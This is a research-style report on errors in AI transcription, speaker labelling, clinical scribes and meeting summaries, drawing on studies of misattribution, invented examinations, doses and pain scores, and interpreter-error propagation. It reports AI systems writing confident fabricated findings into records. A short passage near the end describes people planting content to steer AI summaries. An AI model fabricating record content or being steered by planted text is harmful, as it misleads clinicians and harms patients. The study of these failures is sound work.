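ThyVoice has the best mean score, 47.13 against 54.75 for the next system (lower is better), but it is the researchers' own product. Its lead also depends heavily on the two dinner parties. On the office meetings, the freely available research system SE-DiCoW beat ThyVoice both with and without added noise. ElevenLabs was close behind. Its scores varied across three runs of the same recordings, and its best run also beat ThyVoice in both office conditions.

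ThyVoice used its own method to recognise people across recordings, while the other seven systems relied on PyannoteAI's voiceprint service. Their results therefore depend partly on that service, and a company that uses ElevenLabs with a different one might get quite different results.

These scores also include wrong and missing words, so they don't mean that around half of the words went to the wrong person. On the original office recordings, ElevenLabs had a WER of 30%, a cpWER of 34% and an SI-cpWER of 36%, so most of its errors were probably wrong or missing words. On the dinner parties, the figures were 35%, 44% and 74%, and the main problem was recognising people from one piece to the next. The recordings are deliberately hard, and any of these systems should do better in an ordinary meeting where people have their own microphones and mostly take turns.

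Speaker recognition can mistake one person for several. The office meetings involved 12 people, but the systems identified between 14 and 75 with the original sound. With added noise, the count reached 124 for OpenAI's transcripts. Someone searching these transcripts for everything one colleague said would find only part of it.

Merging two people is probably worse than splitting one, because it gives each of them the other's statements. Overlapping speech can contribute to merging if it gets into a voiceprint. In a smaller test on 20 meetings, Vispute and colleagues let ThyVoice use overlapping speech to recognise people. The cpWER stayed at about 43%, but the SI-cpWER rose from 41% to 68%.

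### Why a wrong name is hard to notice

Misattributed words are harder to notice than garbled ones because somebody really said them, and a person who attended may even remember hearing them. In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how ambient scribes work, Kuhn (2026) warns that a clinician's question can be recorded as something the patient reported, and family history as the patient's own. A note with these errors may still read naturally.

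Readers can catch some wrong speaker labels from the sentence itself. For example, "You need to stop smoking" looks odd under the patient's name. First-person statements are harder to catch because "I" fits whoever the label names, and people usually describe symptoms, admit things and make promises in the first person. If two suspects are talking on a recorded phone call, "I took the money" is equally plausible under either name, so a wrong label can attribute one suspect's admission to the other without readers noticing.

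People may notice a wrongly assigned promise fairly soon, because somebody will ask Ben about the deposit and he will say he never offered to pay it. By then Asha may have forgotten that she offered, so it is easier to correct speaker labels during the meeting. If a medical note attributes the dizzy man's symptom to his wife, nobody is likely to ask her about it until a clinician acts on the note.

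### Measured errors in consultations

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) measured how often transcripts of clinical conversations attribute words to the wrong speaker. Medical students interviewed actors playing patients in 12 consultations of about 14 minutes each, recorded by a microphone in the ceiling. Google's NotebookLM, a general-purpose AI tool, transcribed the recordings in mid-2025.

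In an average consultation, NotebookLM got 15 of 206 speaking turns wrong (7.3%) and attributed 48 words to the wrong speaker (2.2%). About five of the errors in each consultation changed the meaning. The number of wrong turns ranged from two to 47 per consultation.

Overlapping speech accounted for only 16% of the misattributed words, so asking people not to interrupt each other would not have prevented most of the errors. Consultations with more turns tended to have more errors, which fits *MS-Bench*'s finding that speaker labels are often wrong near a change of speaker.

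Better sound seemed to reduce errors. Nolan and Burke had pairs of people read out six of the consultations near a better microphone. The share of misattributed words fell from 1.5% to 0.7%, and errors that changed the meaning fell from four per consultation to one. But the readers didn't talk over each other, so the microphone can't explain all of the improvement.

A study by He and colleagues found no consistent link between poor sound and wrong labels, but it excluded overlapping speech and the moments around a change of speaker, where most of the difficulty lies. In office meetings studied by Vispute and colleagues, adding noise raised the share of speech that DiariZen assigned to the wrong speaker from 5.7% to 8.7%. Moving the microphone closer is probably worthwhile.

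Before the main study, Nolan and Burke tried three tools on two of these consultations:

| Tool | Word errors | Words given to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| AssemblyAI | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Otter.ai | 18.5% | 8.9% |

Two consultations are too few to rank the tools, but the tool with the fewest word errors did not have the fewest misattributed words. A clinic that chose by word error rate alone could overlook a tool that attributes more words to the right speaker.

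All 12 consultations followed the same medical case and had only two speakers. Speakers would probably be harder to tell apart in a visit with a child and two parents. But the researchers counted errors only in the transcripts, not in notes written from them. A language model writing a note could work out that "Any chest pain?" was the doctor's question even if the transcript gave it to the patient, so the rate of misattribution in finished notes could be well below five per visit.

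*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) rated how six AI scribes handled several speakers, four as "good" and two as "poor". These are overall ratings, so they don't show how often the scribes attributed words to the wrong speaker.

### Cases from clinics

Clinicians who use AI scribes describe drafts that attribute information to the wrong person, though their accounts can't show how common these errors are. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system. They reported drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant status to the patient. Another draft included a conversation with a nurse who had come in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order. One clinician said the scribe had presented the clinician's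 own diagnosis "as if the patient said it".

The clinicians in these examples noticed the errors and corrected them. Interviews like these can't reveal the ones that nobody noticed.

Correct speaker labels would not have prevented all of these errors. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a clinician recalls a patient who mentioned that his wife's leg also hurt, and the scribe put her leg pain in his note. The system could have labeled the patient's words correctly and still attributed the pain to the wrong person when it wrote the note.

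Maxim Topaz, who studies AI scribes at Columbia University, expects more trouble in family meetings, children's appointments and visits with an interpreter. This is his expert judgment, given in an interview with Shryock (2025) in *Are AI scribes safe?*, without error rates for those visits. Even a correct speaker label could mislead in interpreted visits, because interpreters normally speak in the first person. When an interpreter says "I have pain in my chest", she is describing the patient's pain.

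There is plenty of data on error rates in meeting transcripts, but less evidence about the consequences of those errors. Vispute and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether wrong speaker labels lead to wrong decisions or to tasks being assigned to the wrong people.

### A transcript in an Indiana appeal

The legal evidence comes from one case, *Williams v. State*, which the Court of Appeals of Indiana decided on July 23, 2026. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports that the man appealing had sold drugs to someone who died of an overdose. In a footnote, the court complained about the trial transcript, which listed the trial court as the speaker of the prosecution's closing argument and of a motion that was presumably also the prosecution's. The transcript listed the bailiff as the speaker of an objection that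 presumably came from the defendant's side.

The court inferred from the errors that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript. Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) says the mistakes almost certainly came from speech recognition that the court reporter didn't correct. Neither had direct evidence of what software the reporter used, and a person typing up a recording can also put the wrong name beside a line.

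The errors did no known harm. According to *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, the court didn't find them serious enough to impede its review of the case, which involved a 40-year sentence. The post adds that a lawyer who takes over for the appeal wasn't at the trial, so they can't tell which parts of the transcript are accurate.

The appeal judges could spot these errors because trial judges don't give the prosecution's closing argument and bailiffs don't raise objections. If the transcript had swapped the answers of two witnesses who were both at the scene, the judges would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

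## What do AI summaries and clinical notes leave out or make up?

A summary can be wrong even when the transcript behind it records every word correctly and attributes it to the right speaker. The system has to select what matters, interpret what people meant and arrange the result under headings. It can change the message at any of these steps, and the summary will usually still read well.

### Selecting, inferring and filling in a form

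AI notes leave out the chat at the start of a visit, along with patients' concerns and their own accounts of being ill, according to a University of Edinburgh review covered in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). If a patient mentions on arrival that she has slept badly since her husband left, that could be small talk or the most important thing she says in the visit, and the system has to either include it or leave it out. The review's analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces, so it is better evidence of what clinicians worry about than of how often these omissions happen.

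The system also has to infer what people meant, and it can get this wrong even with a perfect transcript. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a scribe that kept the meaning when it turned talk about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations". But participants also reported a note that recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews recalls a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe inferred that she was vegetarian. At the cardiology clinic in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a patient described his past cancer care, and the draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

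Errors can also come from a note's template. Many clinical notes follow one called SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician observes or measures), assessment and plan. If nobody examined the patient, the examination section should be blank or state that no examination took place. But in most notes that a language model has learned from, that section probably contains findings, so the model is likely to write findings anyway. A template can cause omissions too, if it has no obvious place for something important.

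### Examinations that never happened

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found this in notes of telephone consultations. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British general practice with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

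AI models did the searching and most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each of these against the transcript, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 findings, which covered roughly 265 distinct errors because different searches often found the same one.

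Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one surviving error. The figure falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded. The scribes had no access to patient records, but a scribe connected to a clinic's records would normally have the patient's name and the date.

These were the five largest groups of errors:

| Error | Distinct errors (approximate) | Consultations | Example |
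|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 47 | 33 | The doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halved the dose |
| Invented name or sex | 49 | 34 | The recording of the name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug |
| Missing diagnosis | 32 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
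| Invented dates | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| Examinations that never took place | 13 | 10 | A note of a telephone call described a rash as if the doctor had seen it |

During the telephone call about the rash, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Two of the three scribes recorded examinations that hadn't taken place. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations were remote, so they can't give a rate for this error. It is serious because the next doctor will treat a recorded finding as something a colleague saw, when the patient only described it.

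Some of the other errors would be just as hard to spot. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. Scribes also recorded proposals as facts. One note listed a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, and another listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. A note also recorded a thumb spica, a kind of splint, as applied after the clinician had said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm".

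One scribe worked from written transcripts instead of audio, so it could not mishear anyone. The reviewers still confirmed an error in 21% of its notes, and those errors must have arisen when it wrote the notes. The rates for the two scribes that worked from audio were 40% and 42%, but the products differ in other ways, so mishearing may not explain the gap. All the missing diagnoses in the table also came from the transcript-based scribe, with both templates the researchers tried, which suggests that the format of its notes was at fault.

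### How the review instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on their method. They had Claude Opus 5 recheck 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, against the same notes and transcripts but with a different instruction. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor. The share of possible errors the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

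| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if a reviewer would want it corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were the same throughout, so the "one note in three" figure depends as much on how strict the reviewers were as on how good the scribes were. Under the lenient instruction, reviewers found that nearly every note needed some correction. Even under the strict instruction, replacing one company's reviewing model with another's doubled the share of notes judged to have an error.

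Which figure is right depends on what it is used for. The strict count is useful to a hospital that wants to know how often notes contain an error beyond reasonable dispute, but a doctor deciding whether she can sign a draft unread needs the lenient one.

The clinicians who checked samples of the results seemed closer to the lenient standard. Between them, a physician on the research team and an independent clinician upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. They also reviewed 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine. This is weaker support than it seems, because the two accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. People asked to check a list of suspected errors may tend to agree with it.

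The strict standard also affected which errors were counted. The models confirmed 32.2% of the possible wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether an omitted fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a hurried reader might not look. The strict count therefore probably understates omissions. The companion paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges are poor at noticing omissions in any case.

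Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that scribes need evaluating. They published their instructions to the models and the evidence from the transcripts but withheld the notes and the product names, so outsiders cannot recheck the results for a particular scribe.

### Physicians judging their own drafts

Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports more reassuring figures from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of these drafts themselves, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and things someone had said but the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. Taylor concludes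 that 94.7% of the notes were free of significant errors.

That conclusion depends on what "significant" means. The physicians rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5, and only errors rated 4 or 5 counted as significant. Errors rated 3 included a false statement that the patient was on methadone and an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, which contradicted the treatment plan. Many patients would call those significant. 32% of the notes had at least one error rated above 0.

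This is almost the same as Fox and colleagues' 31.3%, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The physicians worked from memory, so they could easily have accepted a plausible invention as something they had forgotten. But they also counted as an omission anything they would have included themselves, a looser test than the AI reviewers applied.

If the 5.3% rate of serious errors in the 356 drafts was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error before anybody edited them. The 356 drafts may not have been typical, because the physicians were volunteers and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts they had agreed to.

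### Comparison with human note-takers

None of these figures shows whether a scribe's notes are worse than the ones doctors write themselves. Doctors also forget things and record things that didn't happen. Fox and colleagues cite a company's evaluation of its own scribe, which found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues independently compared clinical notes written by AI scribes and by people for the US Veterans Health Administration. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and to 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. NEJM Clinician adds that three people wrote notes for each visit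 and six raters scored each note.

The human notes scored higher for all five visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives these averages, out of a possible 50:

| Visit | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure care | 38.4 | 32.8 |

The score is the sum of ratings for ten qualities, each out of five, so the AI notes for the noisy visit averaged about two out of five per quality. HealthDay (2026) reports that the scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, followed by organization and usefulness. Low thoroughness fits the evidence that scribes leave things out, but a note with no false statements can also score badly because it is disorganized.

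The scoring method also has problems. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency department notes in which two raters using the original version of this scale hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.07). But inconsistent raters would tend to obscure a difference between humans and machines, and are unlikely to have created a gap of 23 points. A more serious limitation is that the human note-takers were writing for a study and had a recording. A doctor rushing to finish notes after seeing 20 patients may do worse.

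### Why published error rates differ so much

Studies also count different things. Kuhn cites one that found at least one error in 70% of draft notes, and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of key clinical facts. Fox and colleagues cite a third, by people connected to a vendor, in which doctors found hallucinations in about 1.5% of sentences.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because small error rates per sentence add up over a whole note, as they do with translated sentences. If 1.5% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one. A vendor could accurately quote 1.5% and a critic 36% for the same product.

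Percentages of errors are even easier to misread, because the percentage that are omissions falls when a study finds more errors of other kinds. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues discuss, and 23% in their own. The lower figure doesn't by itself show an improvement, since the AI reviewers were much more likely to confirm a wrong dose than a missing fact. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to Taylor's 18%.

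Overall ratings can hide errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that all six scribes it tested omitted content, yet rated every scribe's medical notes "good" or "excellent".

### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

Public bodies have to choose scribes on the basis of tests like these, and the Canadian province of Ontario gave the results very little weight. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, sent the same two simulated recordings to every company that wanted to be on its list of approved suppliers. Medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) later reviewed their comments on the 20 companies that won approval:

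| Problem in the notes | Approved scribes |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one of the two tests | 17 of 20 |
| Mental health details wholly or partly missing in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Some notes said "no masses found", though nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. Like the telephone examinations, this reassuring finding could stop a later doctor from checking.

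These are counts of scribes that made an error at least once, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Every company received the same recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could account for much of that figure. The counts could also be too low, because the companies produced their notes offline and could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result, although they signed statements that they hadn't edited the notes.

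In the scoring used to approve companies, accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, about 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a company could get zero for it and still win approval.

Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the tests are several years old and that newer systems are better. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the tests are too old to reflect what those 20 companies sell today. But the notes Fox and colleagues examined contain the same kinds of error, and most of those notes date from August 2026.

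### What a clinician's signature adds

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said in response to the audit that doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions, CP24 (2026) reported. This is the usual assurance about scribes, and regulators rely on it too. Under British guidance from July 2026, which Fox and colleagues cite, a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, because the clinician reviews the summary.

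It is hard to find out how many errors the review catches. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, argues that published studies don't show that clinicians do this kind of checking or that they are good at it. Fox and colleagues didn't measure this either.

*For the record*, a review, cites the most encouraging figure, from a study in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If physicians caught the same proportion of the serious errors in Taylor's sample, about one signed note in 150 would still contain one. But they may well catch fewer. Speech recognition often makes obvious errors, as when software at the cardiology clinic turned the heart drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". A made-up normal examination is harder to notice because it reads like a real one.

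In a vendor's preprint that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the difference could be false alarms by the automated reviewer, but if most of the additional errors it found are real, clinicians working without help miss most errors.

Across 960 notes in Taylor's pilot, physicians typically changed 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Most of the drafts that physicians assessed had nothing wrong with them, so an untouched note isn't proof of carelessness. But one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, and the quality of the scribe's drafts probably didn't differ that much between them. Some of the gap must come from taste in writing, but some may come from how closely they read.

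The British general practitioners surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care* varied in a similar way. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 41% said they corrected nearly all of its notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Guo and colleagues had earlier found that clinicians edited the assessment and plan most heavily. That makes sense because those sections determine what happens next, but invented examinations and family histories usually appear elsewhere in the note.

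Careful checking also takes up time that scribes are supposed to save. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that adds up to an hour and a half. According to the Edinburgh review, scribes tend to write longer notes than clinicians do, so there is more to check.

When an AI scribe is usually right, checking its notes feels pointless. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), asked in an interview quoted by Medical Economics whether he would be fully attentive to the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. "If I'm human, the answer is no," he said. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. Ontario didn't require doctors to confirm that they had read their notes, and its auditor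 recommended that AI scribes require this confirmation. A checkbox would remind doctors of the rule, but a tired doctor could tick it without reading the note.

Hospitals can't assume that clinicians will report the errors they find. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that UCSF physicians sent from inside the scribe app. Over 16 months, 470 physicians used the scribe for 50,123 visits but sent written comments on only 467 of them (0.93%). One physician wrote 151 of the comments, and 415 physicians wrote none. Of the 390 safety comments, 72 were about medicines, including wrong doses, and others were about notes listing conditions that the patient didn't have. If UCSF's scribe made errors about as often as the one in Taylor's pilot, physicians reported only a small fraction of them. Dai and colleagues point out that many physicians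 probably fix errors without reporting them.

### What the patient can check

Patients could catch some errors that a later doctor could not. They know whether anyone examined them, whether it was their mother or their grandmother who had cancer, and whether they are vegetarian. They are less likely to catch a wrong dose, unless they remember what the doctor said, and they may not recognize their own words when these are rewritten in clinical terms.

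A patient can check the note only if somebody shows it to him, and neither Fox and colleagues nor Taylor had patients check any. When Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, learned that a scribe was recording her own appointment, she asked her doctor to look over the transcript afterwards, Canadian Healthcare Technology reports. Most patients wouldn't know to ask for even that. A clinic could instead read the main points of the draft back to the patient before he leaves, so he can correct errors and mention anything it missed.

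The Edinburgh review warns that people may be reluctant to mention drug use or domestic violence while a system is recording them. An accurate note would then leave out information the doctor needed, and nobody could find the omission by checking the note.

### Case notes in social work

In social work, a sentence that an AI tool omits or invents may concern whether a child is safe at home. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026). The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools write but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are and what they think human oversight means. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns of new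 ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences, though interviews can't show how often that happens.

Choosing what to include may be an even bigger problem in social work than in medicine, because a social worker's notes build up over months and a detail's significance may depend on the rest of the case. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on records from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could follow broad themes through a case, but they couldn't reliably pick out the notes relevant to the family's goals, and they did worse as cases became more complex. A summary based on the wrong notes could mislead a judge or a new social worker even if every sentence in it were accurate.

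What a summary includes can also depend on who is speaking. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined AI summaries of life-story interviews. The models gave too little weight to emotionally important events. They also emphasized work for Black women and leisure for white women, and were much less likely to identify self-awareness as a value for Black men. Larger models weren't necessarily better. A reader would have to compare many summaries to notice these differences between groups.

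People outside the profession seem to trust human checking a great deal, although its effectiveness remains largely unmeasured. Slides from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, describe an experiment in which 1,127 carers in England each considered a social worker's visit recorded in one of three ways: ordinary notes, an AI summary the social worker had checked, or an unchecked AI summary. The carers were fairly happy with the checked summary and strongly disliked the unchecked one.

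### Meeting summaries

There is less evidence on meeting summaries, but a heading such as "Action items" can encourage the same errors as a clinical template. If Asha says, "I could ask the supplier for a discount," a system may write, "Asha will ask the supplier for a discount." The same kind of error occurred with the two antibiotics that a doctor had offered as alternatives. If the meeting reached no decision, a section called "Decisions" makes the system more likely to report one anyway.

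*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) tested GPT-4o's summaries for gender errors, using accurate transcripts so that any error would come from the summarizing. It scored giving a participant the wrong gender separately from assigning a gender when nothing in the transcript indicated one. The second error is the same as the invented sex in Fox and colleagues' clinical notes. The guessed gender will often be right by chance, which makes the error easy to overlook, but even then the system had no basis for the guess.

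People can also distort a summary on purpose. Someone who knows that an AI system will summarize a meeting or document can plant content meant to steer the summary in their favour, and a reader who sees only the summary may not notice. Unlike ordinary errors, which can affect any side, planted ones serve somebody's interests, so they matter most in negotiations, complaints and disputes. In those cases, each side should have access to the original and a chance to object before anyone relies on the summary.

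## What happens when one system's error becomes the next system's input?

When a patient and a doctor speak through an interpreter, an ambient scribe has to draft the note partly from the interpreter's version of what they said. If the interpreter makes a mistake, the scribe can copy it into the medical record, where the next doctor will read it as the patient's account. Many AI intermediaries work in chains like this, and a later system can pass on an earlier error and also hide it.

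### An interpreter's mistakes in an AI-written note

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, 2026) tested whether a human interpreter's errors carried over into the notes of two AI scribes. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five scripted consultations as patient, clinician and interpreter. The interpreter made 20 planned mistakes, 10 when interpreting the patient and 10 when interpreting the clinician. Both scribes then processed the recordings, and two investigators checked which mistakes appeared in the English notes.

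| Interpreter's errors | Number | In scribe A's notes | In scribe B's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| In the patient's words | 10 | 8 (80%) | 10 (100%) |
| In the clinician's words | 10 | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |
| Omissions | 9 | 6 (67%) | 7 (78%) |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 (57%) | 4 (57%) |
| Additions | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |

The clinician spoke English, so a scribe writing an English note could use her words directly and ignore the interpreter's Spanish. The only English version of the patient's words was the interpreter's. When the interpreter translated an itching throat as a burning one, both notes recorded burning. This reliance on the interpreter is probably the main reason for the gap between patient and clinician, but Rabotin couldn't confirm it without the scribes' internal transcripts.

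The low rates for the clinician's words understate the risk to patients because they count only errors that reached the notes. In one consultation, the clinician recommended two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six, so the study counted the error as not having spread, even though the patient had heard four. At 500 mg a tablet, two tablets every four hours is 6,000 mg a day, above the usual maximum of 4,000 mg. If the patient later came to harm, the note would suggest that he had ignored correct advice.

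In another consultation, the clinician asked about black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools, although nobody had asked him about them in a language he understood. The scribes seem to have matched the clinician's question about black stools with the patient's answer about blood.

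That could be counted as the interpreter's error spreading or as a new error by the scribe. Rabotin counted it as spreading, along with a similar case in which scribe A reported "no other hearing problems" after the interpreter left out the patient's remark that he didn't hear well. Without these cases, the total falls from 55% to 45% for scribe A and from 60% to 55% for scribe B. Scribe A's rate becomes 70% for the patient's words and 20% for the clinician's, and scribe B's becomes 100% and 10%, so the gap between patient and clinician remains.

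Scribe A, which explicitly supported Spanish, recovered two details that the interpreter had left out. A caregiver said that a child coughed at night and wheezed when he breathed, but the interpreter mentioned only the cough. Scribe A's note included the wheezing, so the scribe must have used the original Spanish. It also recovered a mention of yellow crust on a rash, which can indicate a bacterial infection.

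These two cases are a good argument for keeping both languages, because the original can include what the interpretation left out. But a clinician who doesn't know Spanish never heard about the wheezing, so when she checks the draft against her memory, she may delete the wheezing from it as an invention. She would need to see the caregiver's Spanish words and a translation beside that line to know that the scribe was right and the interpretation was incomplete.

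A scribe can do this only if it handles both languages well. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summaries were worse when patients switched between languages, and *Beyond Time Saved* notes that researchers have only partly examined interpreted consultations.

Rabotin's percentages are rough, since 11 errors out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 77%. The consultations were scripted and played to the scribes from recordings. The tests date from August 2025, so current versions may behave differently. The study measured how many errors spread but did not measure how often interpreters make them.

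### How a garbled line becomes a good sentence

A language model given a garbled transcript tends to write something that makes sense, because it has learned to produce likely text. This removes the odd wording that might have made a reader suspicious. A typist who can't make out a word, by contrast, can leave a gap or a question mark.

In an example from *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026), a speech recogniser turned "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, into "oxyconosol", which isn't a drug. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, correcting the transcript without the audio, changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid. A pharmacist would query "oxyconosol" but could easily accept "oxycontin". When the model also had the audio, it produced the right name.

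Correction can also damage text that was right. The researchers had Gemini transcribe Russian speech and English medical dictation, then correct its own drafts. When it made corrections without the audio, it introduced an error into 13% to 32% of the drafts that had been entirely correct, depending on the set of recordings, compared with 1% to 3% when it had the audio. In one case "loss of hair" became "loss of hearing". The average word error rate for the medical recordings didn't rise, because other changes offset the damage.

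Some of these errors were only differences in spelling. The instructions differed too, but the text-only ones were more cautious, so they probably don't explain the extra damage. A second model, Voxtral, rarely changed anything and didn't show the same pattern. Correction without audio can also help. Gemini corrected "forxa" to Forxiga, a diabetes drug, when it had only the text, but not when it had the audio. A corrector may therefore improve a transcript overall while making the remaining errors harder to see. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) recommends marking corrected passages in transcripts that serve as records, such as meeting minutes.

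A better language model can't reliably restore information that the speech recogniser has lost. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), models of differing ability lost similar amounts of accuracy when they answered questions from faulty transcripts. A single wrong character could change the question. Adding a disclaimer to the prompt made little difference to three of the four models tested and made the fourth slightly worse.

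Even a small increase in transcription errors can matter. *Beyond WER* added steady background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations and gave the transcripts to the same note-writing model each time. The noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of outputs that an AI judge rated unsafe. In one example, the distance a patient could climb before feeling breathless changed from three or four flights of stairs to three or four steps. In another, two hours of intense pain became two days. Both altered sentences read normally, so the note-writing model had no obvious sign of an error.

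The risk also depends on whether the next system must give an answer. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, gave seven language models transcripts that contained no information about the speaker's pain. When the models could decline to give a pain score, six of them nearly always did. When they had to answer, most reported low confidence, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave confident invented scores 53% and 76% of the time. If a form requires a pain score, a model could therefore add an invented one to the record when the transcript has no information about pain.

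### Summaries that become vague

A bad transcript can also make a summary less detailed. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, had GPT-4o summarize phone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. The model worked from a human translation, a machine translation of an accurate transcript, or a machine translation of a machine transcript. In the last case, the conversation passed through three AI systems in turn.

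With both kinds of machine error, the share of important facts that the summaries covered fell by nearly half. But the conversation still supported more than 90% of the statements in the summaries, because GPT-4o had switched to general statements that were mostly true. The summaries still read smoothly and were about the usual length, so a reader would not know how much was missing.

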